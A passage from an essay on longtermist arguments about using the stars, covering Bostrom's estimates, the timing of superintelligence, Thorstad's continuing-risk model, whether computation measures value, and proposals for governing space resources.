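Bostrom replies that using the stars may still matter greatly on person-affecting views. If nobody now alive could live to use them, extinction would shorten each person's life by an average of about 40 years, a disaster he compares with poverty and disease. But because new technology might halt ageing, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to use the stars below about 1 per cent. Those people might then live for billions of years.

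This reply weakens the case for safety over speed, because people who die of old age while waiting would miss the benefit. Bradbury's hurry to build computers for uploads makes sense on this view. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied the same reasoning to AI. He found that if only the interests of existing people count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, just as risky surgery can be worth accepting when an illness would otherwise be fatal.

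For example, if someone has 40 years left and would live another 1,000 if superintelligence went well, any chance of immediate death below 96 per cent would still leave them expecting to gain years. The models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also allow for safety research and for later years being worth less. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. When Bostrom introduced the paper online, he wrote that he had left the effect on future generations for later work, and that choosing the best timing overall would require considering it.

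### Vast values and tiny probabilities

If 10³⁸ people could live in each century for a billion years, the future would contain 10⁴⁵ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁰ would then save 10¹⁵ lives on average, more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today. A utilitarian who maximised expected value would have to prefer that reduction to saving everyone on Earth from certain death, if saving them had no effect on the risk of extinction. Nobody could tell whether an action had reduced the risk by so little or increased it.

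Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and some would respond by ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold. But many tiny risks can add up to a large one. An airline that ignored every one-in-a-million fault would eventually have a crash.

The other reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to David Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. This is a good defence of the claim that the future matters, but it doesn't show that any one person or charity can change the odds by more than a tiny amount.

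### What if the danger never ends?

Thorstad's own objection accepts utilitarianism and expected value. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks what reducing the risk of extinction is worth if the danger continues in later centuries. If each century of human existence has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. When r is 20 per cent, this is only four times the value of one century.

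Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, and survival is worth v/r, counting this century and those that follow. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv. Even removing this century's risk would be worth no more than one century's value, because the later centuries would be as dangerous as before.

The result changes if the danger soon passes. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries, the same cut would be worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that settling space would end the danger quickly. It would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. Most of the rest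 comes from technology such as engineered diseases and AI, which could spread between nearby planets. A Matrioshka brain would offer even less protection, since it would keep everyone around one star.

But Thorstad's simple formula leaves out the jump in population that such a brain would allow. His extended models include growth, even growth with the cube of time as settlers spread in all directions. At 20 per cent risk, cubic growth makes a one-tenth cut worth about 60 centuries like ours. By Bostrom's figures, a single star could support 10²⁵ simulated people, 10¹⁵ times as many as the ten billion in his biological estimate. If the builders finished their brain in five centuries and the risk stayed at 20 per cent, a one-tenth cut today would be worth about 30 trillion centuries. It would be worth less than one century only if the brain took more than 14,000 years to build.

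Continuing risk therefore doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument if simulated people count and someone can build the brain fairly soon. If only biological people count, using more of the Sun's energy would add almost no one to the present population, and the argument depends on reaching other stars before a disaster.

Thorstad's model is more damaging to the comparison between safety and speed. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk, delaying the brain by a century reduces its expected value by a fifth. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent would then be worth less than six years of delay, instead of Bostrom's ten million. His figure is so large because it assumes that a civilisation can wait safely. A total utilitarian would still be right to minimise existential risk, but moving faster might sometimes reduce it.

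### Does computation measure value?

These calculations all assume that the computers would contain people whose lives were worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that present lives are worthwhile and a civilisation capable of settling the supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. But a civilisation able to provide those conditions might not choose to.

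*Accelerando* describes corporations that use conscious beings as currency, and the Vile Offspring, whose economy has no place for ordinary people. If either society had the computing power that Bostrom assumes, the first step of his argument would count it as 10²⁵ lives. But a star's worth of processors could run people, trading programs or an endless check that there are exactly 32 paperclips. The novel isn't evidence that such societies will exist, but it is a fair counterexample to using computing power as a measure of value.

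To estimate value from the number of operations, one would also have to know what share of them ran conscious minds and how good those lives were on average. The share could be zero, and the average life could be worse than no life at all. If one simulated person in a thousand lived in misery, a single star could contain 10²² miserable people, more than a trillion times the Earth's present population. Whether the happiness of the others could make up for that is a moral question that counting can't settle.

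It also isn't obvious that running the same happy day a million times would be a million times as good, though it would use a million times as much computing. Bostrom allows that diversity might be part of the future's value, and that diversity could grow more slowly as the population rises. His argument requires only that some substantial part of the value keep growing with the number of people.

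A total utilitarian can accept these points and conclude that the quality of the future matters as much as its size. Bostrom already counts outcomes that permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. By his definition, a galaxy full of computers doing nothing of value would be a catastrophe even if it used every star, so "unused" poorly describes what he considers a loss.

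The argument also gives little reason to dismantle our own planets. The Sun is one of 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's supercluster, so leaving its planets alone would reduce his total by at most one part in ten trillion. Anyone who sees even slight value in keeping Mercury as it is could reasonably accept that loss.

### Who should own the stars?

If the stars could support so much, it matters who gets them. In *Space governance*, Moorhouse (2022) argued that we should work out how to share space resources fairly before early decisions become permanent. He and the philosopher William MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers how to prepare for AI that compresses a century of technological progress into a decade.

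MacAskill and Moorhouse see two stages at which one country or company could take a decisive lead. The first is within the solar system, where the earliest to build industry in space might dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. They compare this with Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons. The second is the settlement of other stars. They think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely.

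For the solar system, they suggest that countries could ban the ownership or use of space resources, require approval from the United Nations, or agree on informal norms. These rules could be temporary, or take effect only if AI progress accelerated sharply or the space economy grew to 1 per cent of the Earth's. They propose requiring a high degree of international consensus for missions to other stars. MacAskill's *How to make the future better*, from the same year, adds non-binding agreements between pairs of countries, such as the US-led Artemis Accords.

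They want negotiations to start early because nobody yet knows who will be ahead. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting them all. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have this reason to share. The argument assumes governments that mainly want security and prosperity, which a fraction of the resources would already provide. The two offers would be worth the same to anyone who values every additional star equally, as Bostrom's total utilitarian does.

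Timing also affects whether a rule about other stars could be enforced. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, as much energy as humanity uses in nearly eight hours. No small group could launch one secretly today, but the owner of even a small part of a Dyson swarm could launch thousands, and nobody could call them back. Enforcement would therefore depend on who controlled the Sun's energy.

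MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a temporary ban on interstellar missions would give people time to decide how to share the stars, perhaps with the help of better AI. Ord estimates that waiting a century would put about one fifty-millionth of the reachable universe out of range.
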